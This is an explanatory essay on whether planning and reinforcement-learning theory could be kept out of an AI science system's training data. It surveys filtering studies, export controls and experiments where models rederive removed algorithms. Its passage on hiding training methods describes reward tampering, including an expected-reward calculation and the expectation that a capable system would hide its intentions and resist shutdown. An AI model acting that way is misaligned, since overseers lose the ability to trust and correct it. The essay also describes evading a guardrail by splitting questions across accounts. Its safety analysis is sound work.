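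### The safety argument

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues would put a guardrail around the predictor that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm beyond a set limit. Their main theorem is

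chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is defined by sorting randomly initialised predictors into groups whose members have about the same training error. It is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

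The proof takes a few lines if we assume that C is finite. Most of the argument is about why C and R should both be small. C should be small because training gets no signal about consequences, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. R should be small because the harms in question require many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

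The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, however, because a network answers similar questions in similar ways. One false belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of the predictors in a group held that belief, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also expect such a systematic error to conflict with other evidence and raise the training error. That seems plausible for flattery, which is well documented, but less plausible for harms that have never happened.

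Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm the claim. The argument also holds only if a perfectly honest predictor is safe behind the guardrail, but many individually acceptable answers could add up to something harmful.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions. The case covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. It leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and agents that people build on top of the predictor, which LawZero is already researching.

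### Turning a predictor into an agent

A short program could build the kind of loop around Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues warned about in 2025. The program would store a goal and query Scientist AI for the probability that each plan would achieve it. With ten possible actions at each step and plans of three steps, there are 1,000 plans to check, which a computer can easily handle.

Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only factual questions, and none about what an agent would do. That wouldn't stop this program, because "Would this action make a profit more likely?" is a factual question that mentions no agent. They would also use another copy of the system as a guardrail to block questions whose answers are likely to cause harm. The guardrail would have to recognise a harmful plan from questions that each look harmless. It can check earlier questions too, but a user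 could spread the questions over several accounts.

Bengio and colleagues think agency belongs in separate programs of this kind. People can read such a program, see its goal and put a guardrail on its actions, whereas nobody can reliably read the goals of a network trained by reinforcement learning. This helps a careful operator but gives no protection against one who wants a dangerous agent.

People can also bring back risk by asking for a plan. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a critical post on an AI safety forum, gives the example of asking how to cure cancer. The answer could be a plan that includes building an AI agent to do the research. A guardrail could flag that step if it detected the danger. But longer and more technical plans are harder for people to check, and those are the plans they would most want the system's help with.

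The same post goes too far in arguing that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what, because correlations alone don't show this. Someone who reads the results of a randomised drug trial can learn that the drug works without having treated a patient, and scientific records contain a vast number of such experiments. The argument is stronger for questions that nobody has tested yet, because someone would have to run the experiments. The post is probably right that a laboratory would often move faster if its AI could run them itself.

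The post adds that enough intelligence could easily lead to the other two parts of agency. Intelligence alone doesn't connect a system to the internet, but people may connect it once it is useful enough.

Being able to run code makes it much easier to apply the theory. Value iteration for the drifting instrument takes about ten lines of Python, and a correct program wouldn't give one button an infinite score and then press another. A model that could recite the UCB rule and run code might have avoided most of the errors Schmied and colleagues found. It would still need a good world model and a method that suited its budget.

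Removing textbooks from the training data would do little to restrict such a system if it could download a planner. Its developers would also have to control which software it could run and what that software could access. Bengio and colleagues would let their predictor use a tool only to make its answer to the current question more accurate, and never in a way that trains it to influence the world. A planner that searches a simulated reactor and returns a recipe could meet this condition, but it would not if someone connected it to a company's purchasing account.

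## Whether the theory can be filtered out of training data

Even if developers controlled which software a science system could run, it might still have learned the theory from its training data. Data filtering removes chosen material from that data before training. Researchers have tested it mainly on biology and medicine, where it works fairly well. Planning theory is harder to filter out because many other subjects use the same mathematics.

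### From blocklist to retrained model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. For safety, they tested the models on related but fairly harmless knowledge. They worked in four steps:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had chosen as examples of the unwanted knowledge. After a second check, this gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
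2. A program searched about 410 million web documents and flagged the 8.4% that contained at least two of the terms.
3. In some versions, a classifier (a small neural network trained on labelled examples) read the flagged documents and released those that looked harmless.
4. They trained new models from scratch on what was left. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.

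In tests, the blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but about half of what it flagged was harmless. The strictest version deleted all of the flagged web documents, about 35 million. Even the most elaborate version added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

When the models had to judge each answer separately, the unfiltered model got 36% of the questions right and the strictly filtered one got 24%, about the same as guessing. When they could compare the four answers, strict filtering lowered the score only from 43% to 35%. It barely lowered the average score on general tests, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

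The filtered models' ignorance was also fairly durable. Anyone with a copy of a model can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on text of their choice. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the unwanted material.

However, the filtered models could still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another AI model, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract that contained each answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped models from using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

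Filtering out planning theory has a serious limitation, because a user could easily supply what was removed. The Bellman equation, for example, fits on one line. A user could also supply practical advice. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) reports that models generally gain more from procedures, such as ways to split up a problem or check a plan, than from definitions, formulas and theorems. So filtering can at most limit what a system does without such help.

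### Filtering single words

Deleting whole documents wastes a lot of good text. Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their classifier used the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. In the stricter of two versions, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker.

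To measure the effect, the researchers estimated how much computation an ordinary model would have needed to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, it was about 1/7,000 of the computation actually used, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The model's scores on two medical exams fell to about the level of guessing. It lost a little skill in biology and no measurable skill in other sciences.

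The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger systems. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn from the few examples the filter misses. They also found that even a small rise in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. Developers can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this also removes more good text.

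### Training against the removed text

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens, and also used them to make the model worse at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on a sample of the most medical text, so that the model would predict it less well.

They measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about 1 billion parameters:

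| Method | Tokens needed to recover | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20.4× |

Suppression was much more durable than the alternatives, but 2.09 million tokens is still very little. That is about seven long textbooks, at roughly 300,000 tokens each, or 0.01% of the original training text.

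These budgets are far smaller than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but the two studies measured different things. A model may learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer questions about their content. O'Brien and colleagues' models were also larger and had been trained on far more text.

Most of the damage was to medicine, with some to biology. This spillover would be a bigger problem for planning theory. If a filter wrongly deletes a chapter on mechanics, the model just doesn't learn from it, whereas suppression could train the model to be bad at mechanics.

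### Five terms and three books

Suppose a developer blocks five terms: "Hamiltonian", "value function", "policy", "Bellman" and "control". Like O'Brien and colleagues' filter, this one removes any passage that contains at least two different blocked terms. The table applies this rule to sentences invented to resemble a mechanics text, an economics text and a robotics manual.

| Book | Sentence | Terms found | Result |
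|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | "With friction under control, the pendulum's Hamiltonian stays constant." | 2 | removed |
| Mechanics | "Of all the paths between two points, find the one with the least total cost." | 0 | kept |
| Economics | "The central bank changed its policy to control inflation." | 2 | removed |
| Economics | "Save until a dollar spent now is worth as much as what it would buy later, after discounting." | 0 | kept |
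| Robotics | "Company policy requires an emergency stop on every control panel." | 2 | removed |
| Robotics | "Simulate each possible move two seconds ahead, start the cheapest one, then repeat." | 0 | kept |

All six results are wrong. The filter removes a fact about pendulums, some economic history and a safety rule. It keeps the basic problem of optimal control, a saving rule that economists derive from dynamic programming, and a short description of model predictive control. The filter would correctly remove a textbook chapter that derives the Bellman equation for a value function.

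Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If one term is enough, the filter removes nearly all of Hamiltonian mechanics. If three are required, it keeps the pendulum and the emergency stop, but also more of the theory. The three sentences that contain none of the terms pass the filter at either threshold.

A classifier that reads the context would avoid the most obvious errors, since it could easily learn that a central bank's policy is not a rule for choosing actions in an MDP. *Position* (2026), which argues that censors could also use alignment techniques, similarly notes that keyword filters are good at removing specific facts but that removing abstract concepts takes a model-based filter.

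But context can't settle every case. The Hamilton–Jacobi equation describes how a planet moves, and almost the same equation determines how a controller should steer. Someone would have to decide how to label the equation before training the classifier. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes this difficulty for dangerous knowledge in general, which often shares vocabulary, concepts and causal structure with harmless knowledge. It proposes keeping the dangerous sentences and putting a marker before them so the model can learn what to refuse. That might help against misuse, but the model itself would still have the knowledge.

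Even a good classifier makes many mistakes when its target is rare. Suppose 50,000 of 10 million scientific documents contain planning theory. A classifier that catches 98% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would correctly remove 49,000 documents and mistakenly remove 199,000. Four fifths of the deleted documents would be about other science, and 1,000 documents on planning would remain.

### One idea in many places

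How much those 1,000 documents matter depends on how often they repeat each other. A fact about one virus may appear in only a few papers, but the Bellman equation appears in books on economics, control engineering, statistics and computing, often under different names. Geneticists use the same method to compare DNA sequences, building the best match for long stretches from the best matches for shorter ones. Navigation software uses it to find the shortest route.

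If a filter misses each document with a 2% chance, independently of the others, the chance of removing every copy of an idea falls quickly:

| Documents that contain the idea | Chance of removing all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 600 million |

This doesn't prove that the model would learn the idea, since one copy may not be enough. Medicine is also widely discussed, and Rathi and Radford's filter removed most of it. But medicine has a large vocabulary of its own and consists of many separate facts, so a model would learn only a little of it from a few leftover documents. By contrast, the central idea of dynamic programming can be explained in a paragraph.

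Skill at planning is probably even harder to remove than the written theory. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced which training documents most influenced a model's answers. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of factual questions, but almost never the answer to a reasoning question. For reasoning, the model drew on documents that showed how to solve similar problems. A filter for theorems would miss most such documents, such as a worked example of scheduling machines. It would also miss records of good decisions, like the lists of button presses that taught Schmied and colleagues' model to explore.

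O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Parts of planning theory look like good targets. The UCB-VI algorithm and the solution to the homicidal chauffeur game are precise, have distinctive names and appear mainly in specialist literature, but the idea of choosing an action by its immediate result plus the value of what follows has none of these properties.

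A filter could probably keep a system from learning the advanced theory while leaving the basics. That may not achieve much, since the basics cover a lot of ordinary planning and the system might work out some of the missing parts by reasoning.

### How export controls draw the line

Governments faced a similar problem with missile guidance, which relies on mathematics that any engineering student can learn. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of countries that coordinate their limits on missile exports, controls particular products. Its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) covers rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, and guidance sets for them that are accurate to within 3.33% of the range. At 300 km, half the payloads would land within 10 km of the target.

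The controls also cover software specially designed for these guidance sets, and "technology", meaning specific information needed to develop, produce or use them. This can include formulae and algorithms. But the rules exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, which they define as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim.

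The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses, has similar rules. The version in a guide by Global Affairs Canada has the same two exemptions and also exempts the minimum information needed for a patent application. Governments keep revising the lists of products. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) announced another update, and the EU's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists changes from both groups.

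Under these rules, a published textbook on Kalman filters is exempt, while an unpublished algorithm for a particular missile's guidance set may be controlled. Whether information is controlled depends on what the product can do and whether the information is public, not on the type of mathematics. A data filter based on the same principle would remove weapon designs and keep sequential decision theory.

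Filtering public knowledge out of the training data could still have a real effect. Export controls can't do much about a published book because people can read it, but a model learns only from what its developers and users give it.

Export controls are also more flexible than filtering because a government can license a sale to one customer and refuse it to another, while material filtered out of the training data is missing for every user. One remedy is to train a model so that the sensitive knowledge sits in a small, known group of its parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) explains that developers can then release a version with those parameters to trusted users and a version without them to everyone else. This protects against untrustworthy users but does less to protect against an untrustworthy system, since the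 full version would still exist.

### Hiding how the system was trained

Developers could filter out something much smaller, namely the part of reinforcement learning that explains how AI systems like this one are trained. The argument for doing so comes from Bengio and colleagues, who compare an AI system trained by rewards to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once the bear is big enough, it may realise that it can simply take the fish.

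An AI system's reward is a number in a computer's memory. A simple system may learn only that certain actions lead to high rewards. One that understands how reinforcement learning runs on its computer may infer that each time it succeeded, a high value was written to a particular memory location. It could then conclude that writing the value itself would work better than doing any task.

Suppose such a system has 1,000 tasks left, earns a reward of 1 for each success and succeeds 60% of the time. Working honestly earns 600 on average. Tampering earns 1,000 if nobody stops it, and 0 if people notice immediately and shut it down. Tampering therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being caught is below 40%. Bengio and colleagues expect that a capable system would hide its intentions and wait until it could prevent a shutdown.

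They point out that a system with no experience of tampering would need to understand computing and machine learning very well to predict that it would work. This suggests that a filter might help. The text to be filtered out is also relatively compact, because most writing about how developers train large AI systems is recent and uses special terms such as "reward model". Rathi and Radford suggest a related filter for text about AI alignment and testing, such as descriptions of honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a system into misbehaving. They think their results would probably extend to this filter, but they didn't test it.

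But reinforcement learning theory does not quite contain the knowledge that matters here, which is that a system may be able to tamper with its reward. Bengio and colleagues explain that the theory assumes the source of the reward lies outside the environment, where no action can reach it. A system that had read only the theory would therefore wrongly assume that its own reward was out of reach. It would learn about tampering from training code, descriptions of computer hardware and papers that discuss the danger, including the one by Bengio and colleagues. The developer could filter out those sources instead and keep the theory, including the Bellman equation.

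Such a filter would still remove only one of several necessary conditions. The system must also care about reward, be able to reach the memory and be able to plan far enough ahead. A system with access to its own training computer could find the code there even if its training data left it out, so blocking that access seems more dependable than filtering the data.

### What a filter would cost, and who would pay

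A broad filter on planning theory would remove a good deal of ordinary science from a science system's training data. Physicists would lose the system's help with Hamiltonian mechanics, and biologists would lose its help with a standard way to compare genes. Engineers would lose the most, since many of the aircraft, chemical plants and instruments described earlier depend directly on the theory. Excluding the economics texts would do the system no harm, since it doesn't need them, but it would also do little good, because the same ideas remain in the physics, statistics and computing texts.

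An engineering team with its own specialists could run a separate planner and give the AI system the results. This would be much harder for a small laboratory that wanted the system because it had no specialists.

The smaller filter would leave nearly all of these users unaffected. It would mainly hinder people who work on AI, including safety researchers who might want the system's help in studying reward tampering. Teams that use reinforcement learning to train controllers, like those at LIGO and the tokamaks, would also lose some help, depending on how much training code the filter removed.

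Developers would have to pay for the labels and the training. O'Brien and colleagues report that the existing datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and that they trained their fairly small models under a $476,000 computing contract. Planning theory has no comparable set of expert-labelled papers, and experts would probably disagree about many of the labels. If developers found after training that they had removed too much, they could add the missing text later, which Rathi and Radford's results suggest is much cheaper than starting again.

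Filtering could also weaken models built by people who did not choose to filter. *Position* warns that filtering a public dataset also changes other models trained on it, possibly without their developers' knowledge. A university that trained a physics model on a published "safe" science dataset might not find out why the model was weak at mechanics.

How much ability a model loses to filtering is also hard to measure. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left certain viral genomes out of its training data. Later fine-tuning on such genomes improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. To find out what a science system had lost, its developers would have to train the unfiltered version they were trying to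 avoid building.

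## Whether a capable system would work the theory out again

Suppose a filter removed every text on planning theory from a science system's training data without affecting anything else. The system would still know algebra and probability, and probably how to find the shortest route on a map. The central results of sequential decision theory can be derived from that knowledge in a few steps, though some other results would take many more.

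### From a road map to the Bellman equation

A driver can get home by a bridge or a ferry. The bridge is 10 minutes away, and home is 20 minutes beyond it. The ferry is 15 minutes away, and the crossing home takes 5. The ferry route therefore takes 20 minutes and the bridge route 30. If d(s) is the shortest time home from place s, then

d(s) = min over a of [ time taken by a + d(next place) ]

Now suppose the ferry is full half the time, and the driver then has to wait another 30 minutes. Home is either 5 or 35 minutes from the ferry landing, an average of 20. The ferry route now takes 35 minutes on average, so the bridge is better. The only change to the equation is that an average over the possible outcomes replaces d(next place). Counting rewards instead of minutes, and discounting the later ones, turns it into the Bellman equation.

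The general derivation is hardly longer. The discounted total reward is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = r₀ + γ · [ r₁ + γr₂ + … ]

1. The bracket is the discounted total for someone who starts from the next state, s′.
2. In an MDP the earlier history doesn't matter, so the most anyone can expect from the bracket is V(s′), however they reached s′.
3. The best expected total after taking action a is therefore R(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).
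4. V(s) is the highest of these totals among the available actions.

An endless process has no last step to work back from, but value iteration still works because each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. For the drifting instrument, a starting guess of 0 is wrong by at most 9.17, so 50 sweeps with γ = 0.9 reduce the error to at most 0.05.

Filtering, or estimating a hidden state, requires only conditional probability. Suppose the laboratory can't see whether its instrument has drifted, but has a test that gives a warning 80% of the time when the instrument has drifted and 10% of the time when it hasn't. After one run from a fresh calibration, the probability of drift is 10%. A warning raises it to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. Another run raises it to 52%, and if the test then gives no warning, it falls to 20%. Every filter, including the Kalman filter, repeats these two steps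 of predicting how the state changes and updating on what is observed. Treating the probability of drift as the state in the Bellman equation then gives the theory of POMDPs.

Other results, such as the √(SAH³K) bound on regret and the barrier in Isaacs's car game, take long arguments to derive. A system that lacked them would lose little practical ability.

### Why it took until the 1950s

The derivation is so short that it seems odd nobody published the general method earlier. Part of the explanation is that people had used pieces of it for centuries. In 1654 Blaise Pascal worked backwards to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. Suppose two players have each staked 32 coins, and the first to win three rounds takes all 64. If the score is 2–1, the leader either wins the next round and takes 64 coins, or loses it and has a fair claim to 32 because the score is level. The leader's fair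 share now is the average, 48. This is the Bellman equation for a process with no choice of action.

The general method seems to have appeared once people had many problems that called for it and computers that could do the arithmetic. Several people then found overlapping results within about ten years. Bellman began working on multi-stage decisions in 1949. In 1950 Magnus Hestenes, a specialist in the calculus of variations, wrote a RAND report on aircraft paths of least time, with conditions close to Pontryagin's principle. By 1951 Isaacs had his own equivalent of Bellman's central idea, the "tenet of transition". He came to think of it as a truism and mentioned it only briefly in his book, which he later regretted. Pontryagin's group in Moscow reached its principle in the mid-1950s, also after a military question about aircraft.

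Bellman, Hestenes and Isaacs all worked for RAND, so these discoveries were not all independent. The Moscow group and the separate wartime inventions of sequential analysis are better evidence of independent discovery. But in all these cases, the discoverers were trained mathematicians working on a practical problem. A science system could have the same training, and its users would supply the problems. For example, a user who asks for the cheapest maintenance schedule has posed the question that leads to the Bellman equation.

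### Removing a result and asking for it back

One way to test rederivation is to make a model forget a result and see whether it can work it out again. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a theorem or algorithm along with its "forget-closure", which includes paraphrases, supporting lemmas and any chain of reasoning that leads to the result. The model would then try to derive the result using only permitted axioms and tools, and a proof checker or test cases would judge its answer. The paper contains no experiment.

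The Bellman equation would be a difficult target for this test because its forget-closure would have to include shortest paths, Pascal's division of the stakes, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation and the standard method for comparing DNA sequences. A model that had really lost all of these would be a poor scientist, so its failure to rederive the equation would be weak evidence about whether a useful science system could.

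Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler version in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, using 20 well-known algorithms and three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They trained each model to stop revealing one algorithm, then gave it a programming task that needed that algorithm or something equally fast. The model could run Python code, and after each failed submission a second copy of the model suggested what had gone wrong. The table shows some results for the largest model, Gemma-4-12B, which made 128 attempts at each algorithm at each hint level.

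| Algorithm | What it finds | Success without hints | Success with step-by-step hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum | 98% | 99% |
| Floyd–Warshall | the shortest routes between all pairs of places | 97% | 91% |
| Dijkstra | the shortest routes from one place | 88% | 100% |
| Bellman–Ford | the same, even if some links have negative lengths | 34% | 96% |
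| Prim | the cheapest network that connects every place | 3% | 94% |
| Hungarian | the cheapest way to assign workers to jobs | 0% | 17% |
| Strassen | a faster way to multiply matrices | 0% | 88% |

Kadane's algorithm, Floyd–Warshall and Bellman–Ford are forms of dynamic programming, and Bellman–Ford is essentially value iteration on a road map. These small models could therefore often rebuild basic dynamic programming when a task called for it. Nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model without hints, and most of those were more complicated. Simplicity doesn't fully explain the results. Prim's algorithm is very similar to Dijkstra's, and Gemma presumably still knew Dijkstra's when it tried to recover Prim's.

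The forgetting was incomplete, so some of the successes may have come from memory. In about a quarter of the probes, Gemma's answers still revealed some knowledge of Dijkstra's algorithm after training meant to remove it. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat their recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent.

But some failures probably had causes other than an inability to invent. The forgetting procedure lowered Gemma's average score on a mathematics competition from 82% to 68%. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues left the models' knowledge intact but prevented them from writing the algorithm's name, which alone lowered success by an average of 23 percentage points. The models also tended to give up. Without feedback on failed attempts, their answers grew shorter from round to round, and some attributed the failures to the testing software. Frontier models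 that can work for a day at a time would probably be more persistent.

### Reaching the goal by another route

A system could solve a problem by a different method from the one people found. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems drawn from 1,214 papers from a machine-learning conference. A language model rewrote each abstract as a problem without its solution, and models then tried to solve the problems from memory and reasoning alone. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave an acceptable solution to more than 70% of the problems but matched the published one at most 19% of the time. Another language model judged most of these solutions, and nobody built any of them. In a smaller study with newer problems, 20 human experts compared the models' proposals with the published solutions. When they had a preference, they thought the models' proposals addressed the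 problem better 73.5% of the time.

A developer who checked only whether a filtered model could write down the Bellman equation might miss a different method that did the same job, such as simulating thousands of plans and keeping the best one.

The models did worst when the solution came from another field. One problem was how to speed up AI agents, and the published solution borrowed a technique from computer processors, which start on likely next steps before they know which ones they will need. Neither of the two models whose answers Mishra and colleagues examined proposed this. Bellman, too, took years to see that his method applied to control engineering. So a filtered system might work out dynamic programming for laboratory scheduling without recognizing that the method applies elsewhere, at least until somebody gave it a problem from another field.

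### Models that stop before 1931

A cleaner test uses a model that was never trained on the theory. A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents.

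That date suits the question because probability theory and Hamiltonian mechanics come before it, while Thompson sampling, sequential analysis, dynamic programming and the Kalman filter come after. If talkie could derive the Bellman equation from a description of the drifting instrument, that would be strong evidence that a filtered system could too. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Turing's 1936 account of computing machines, but they report no results.

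Such a test would also have to account for later information leaking into the training data. Some of talkie's training documents had wrong dates, or introductions and footnotes added later. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If talkie produced Wald's stopping rule, nobody could be sure that the rule wasn't in its training data.

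Levine and colleagues tested whether talkie could learn to program, although digital computers did not exist in 1930. They showed it a few Python functions as examples and gave it 100 attempts at each problem in a standard set. All its correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Talkie did far worse than a "modern twin", a model of the same design trained on web pages, which include code. The vintage models improve slowly as they get larger.

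Some of talkie's weakness comes from bad scans rather than missing ideas. In controlled experiments using the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

Other vintage models are smaller. Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis trained GPT-1900 on text written before 1900 to see whether it could work out the physics of the early twentieth century. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM and compares several models. The scores below are for the harder of two sets of school science questions, on which guessing gets about 25%.

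| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 28% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 52% |

Luo and colleagues took more care to keep modern text out of the training data. They removed library stamps and web addresses from the scanned books, and they trained TypewriterLM to follow instructions using only answers built from the words of a historical source. But TypewriterLM can't show much about whether a capable system would rederive the theory. It scores little better than guessing on school science, so it would probably fail to derive the Bellman equation even if the derivation were easy.

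Talkie was the largest vintage model in Levine and colleagues' June 2026 comparison. They planned to release one at the level of GPT-3 that summer. They also estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Even that model would be far weaker than the systems of late 2026.

### A 1930 model that fixes software

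*talkie-1930-coder* describes how Ricardo Olmedo of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, who publishes models as ricdomolm, fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 recordings of AI agents repairing software. Each recording shows an agent reading a description of a fault, inspecting files, running commands and editing the program. He then tested the fine-tuned model on 446 real faults from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair.

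The vintage model repaired 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 of the faults in five runs, an average of 4.48%. After the same fine-tuning, the modern twin averaged 5.75% over three runs, or about 26 faults. The twin seems slightly better, but the difference is only about six faults, and the vintage model's results varied by seven between runs.

This is a striking result for a model that had hardly seen a computer program before fine-tuning. Repairing a fault takes a planning loop, and the recordings teach it by example without explaining any theory, so a filter on textbooks would not have prevented the result. If the recordings were about as long as those in Olmedo's earlier collection, they came to roughly 1.4 billion tokens, or half a percent of talkie's original training text.

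The result doesn't show that talkie invented anything, because it copied the behaviour of the modern language models in the recordings. Both scores are also very low. In *mini-coder*, Olmedo (2025) had earlier fine-tuned a modern model with only 4 billion parameters on 400,000 such recordings, and it repaired 26.8% of the faults in a similar version of the test. That model had four times as many examples and started from Qwen 3, which had learned from vastly more text than talkie or its twin. So the small gap between the twins may mean only that both were too weak for the missing knowledge to matter. A larger pair might show a wider gap or none.

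A much simpler experiment fits the same pattern. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether models about the size of GPT-2 could work out how zero behaves after learning arithmetic without it. The models failed unaided but improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples. Models that had first learned ordinary language needed about half as many. For small models at least, a few examples can help more than a lot of related knowledge.

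### Learning rules from experience

Networks can also learn to explore without any text or demonstrations. In 2016, one group at DeepMind and another at OpenAI and Berkeley separately developed what is now called meta-reinforcement learning. They trained a network with a memory on thousands of bandit problems to maximise its total reward on each one. Then they froze its connections and gave it new bandit problems. The network tried several arms and used the results to settle on a good one, earning rewards close to those of the standard algorithms. Training had favoured exploring about the right amount, so the network learned to do this without being given a formula like UCB.

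In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an automated search to find a learning rule. Many agents played different games while a separate network, the meta-network, determined how each agent updated its behaviour and predictions. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the meta-network so that the agents earned more reward. The resulting rule beat every earlier hand-designed rule on a standard set of 57 Atari games and also did well in environments it hadn't encountered during the search.

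People had not decided in advance what some of the agents' predictions would mean. Oh and colleagues found that the rule used predictions about later moments to correct predictions about the present. The Bellman equation does the same with values, so the search had reproduced part of the theory's central idea in a new form.

However, people used established reinforcement learning theory to design the process that adjusted the meta-network, and they gave the agents a conventional estimate of value. The search also needed an enormous amount of play in games with clear scores. A science system that learned only from documents would have no such experience, but one trained by reinforcement on thousands of long laboratory tasks would have plenty, and might learn to explore whether or not its developers had filtered its reading.

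### What the proofs of 2026 add

All the models in the rederivation tests are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. The best evidence about how well those systems can deduce comes from mathematics. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) lists three of the year's AI proofs: Navier–Stokes in September, then the Riemann hypothesis and VP versus VNP in November. The proof checker Lean can verify the Riemann proof, but human experts did not yet understand it when Humphries wrote. AI has also proved new results in decision theory, such as the bound on Thompson sampling's mistakes.

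The four steps to the Bellman equation are trivial compared with these proofs. However, the systems that produced the proofs were trained on the mathematical literature, including whatever it contains about dynamic programming. Their success shows that they can go well beyond their training data, but not how well they would do if part of it were missing.

This objection is weaker for planning theory than for most subjects. The derivation uses averages, algebra and working backwards, all of which a science system needs for other purposes. It seems very likely that a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could rebuild basic dynamic programming from them if a task required it. Nobody has tested this directly, because that would require training a frontier model from scratch on filtered data.

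Current models find it harder to work out how an unfamiliar system behaves. *Unsatz* (2026) tested nine models on 80 artificial worlds, where they had to find the governing equations from data without knowing their form. GPT 6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while the other seven solved between 17 and 24. Hidden variables were only part of the difficulty, since four of the models still failed in 55 of 72 attempts when they repeated 18 of the worlds with every variable recorded.

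Models solved a world more often when they already had a correct program for a related world with the same mechanism (15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 without one). Filtering out facts about particular systems would therefore probably hold back a capable model for longer than filtering out the Bellman equation, which the model can derive without any data.
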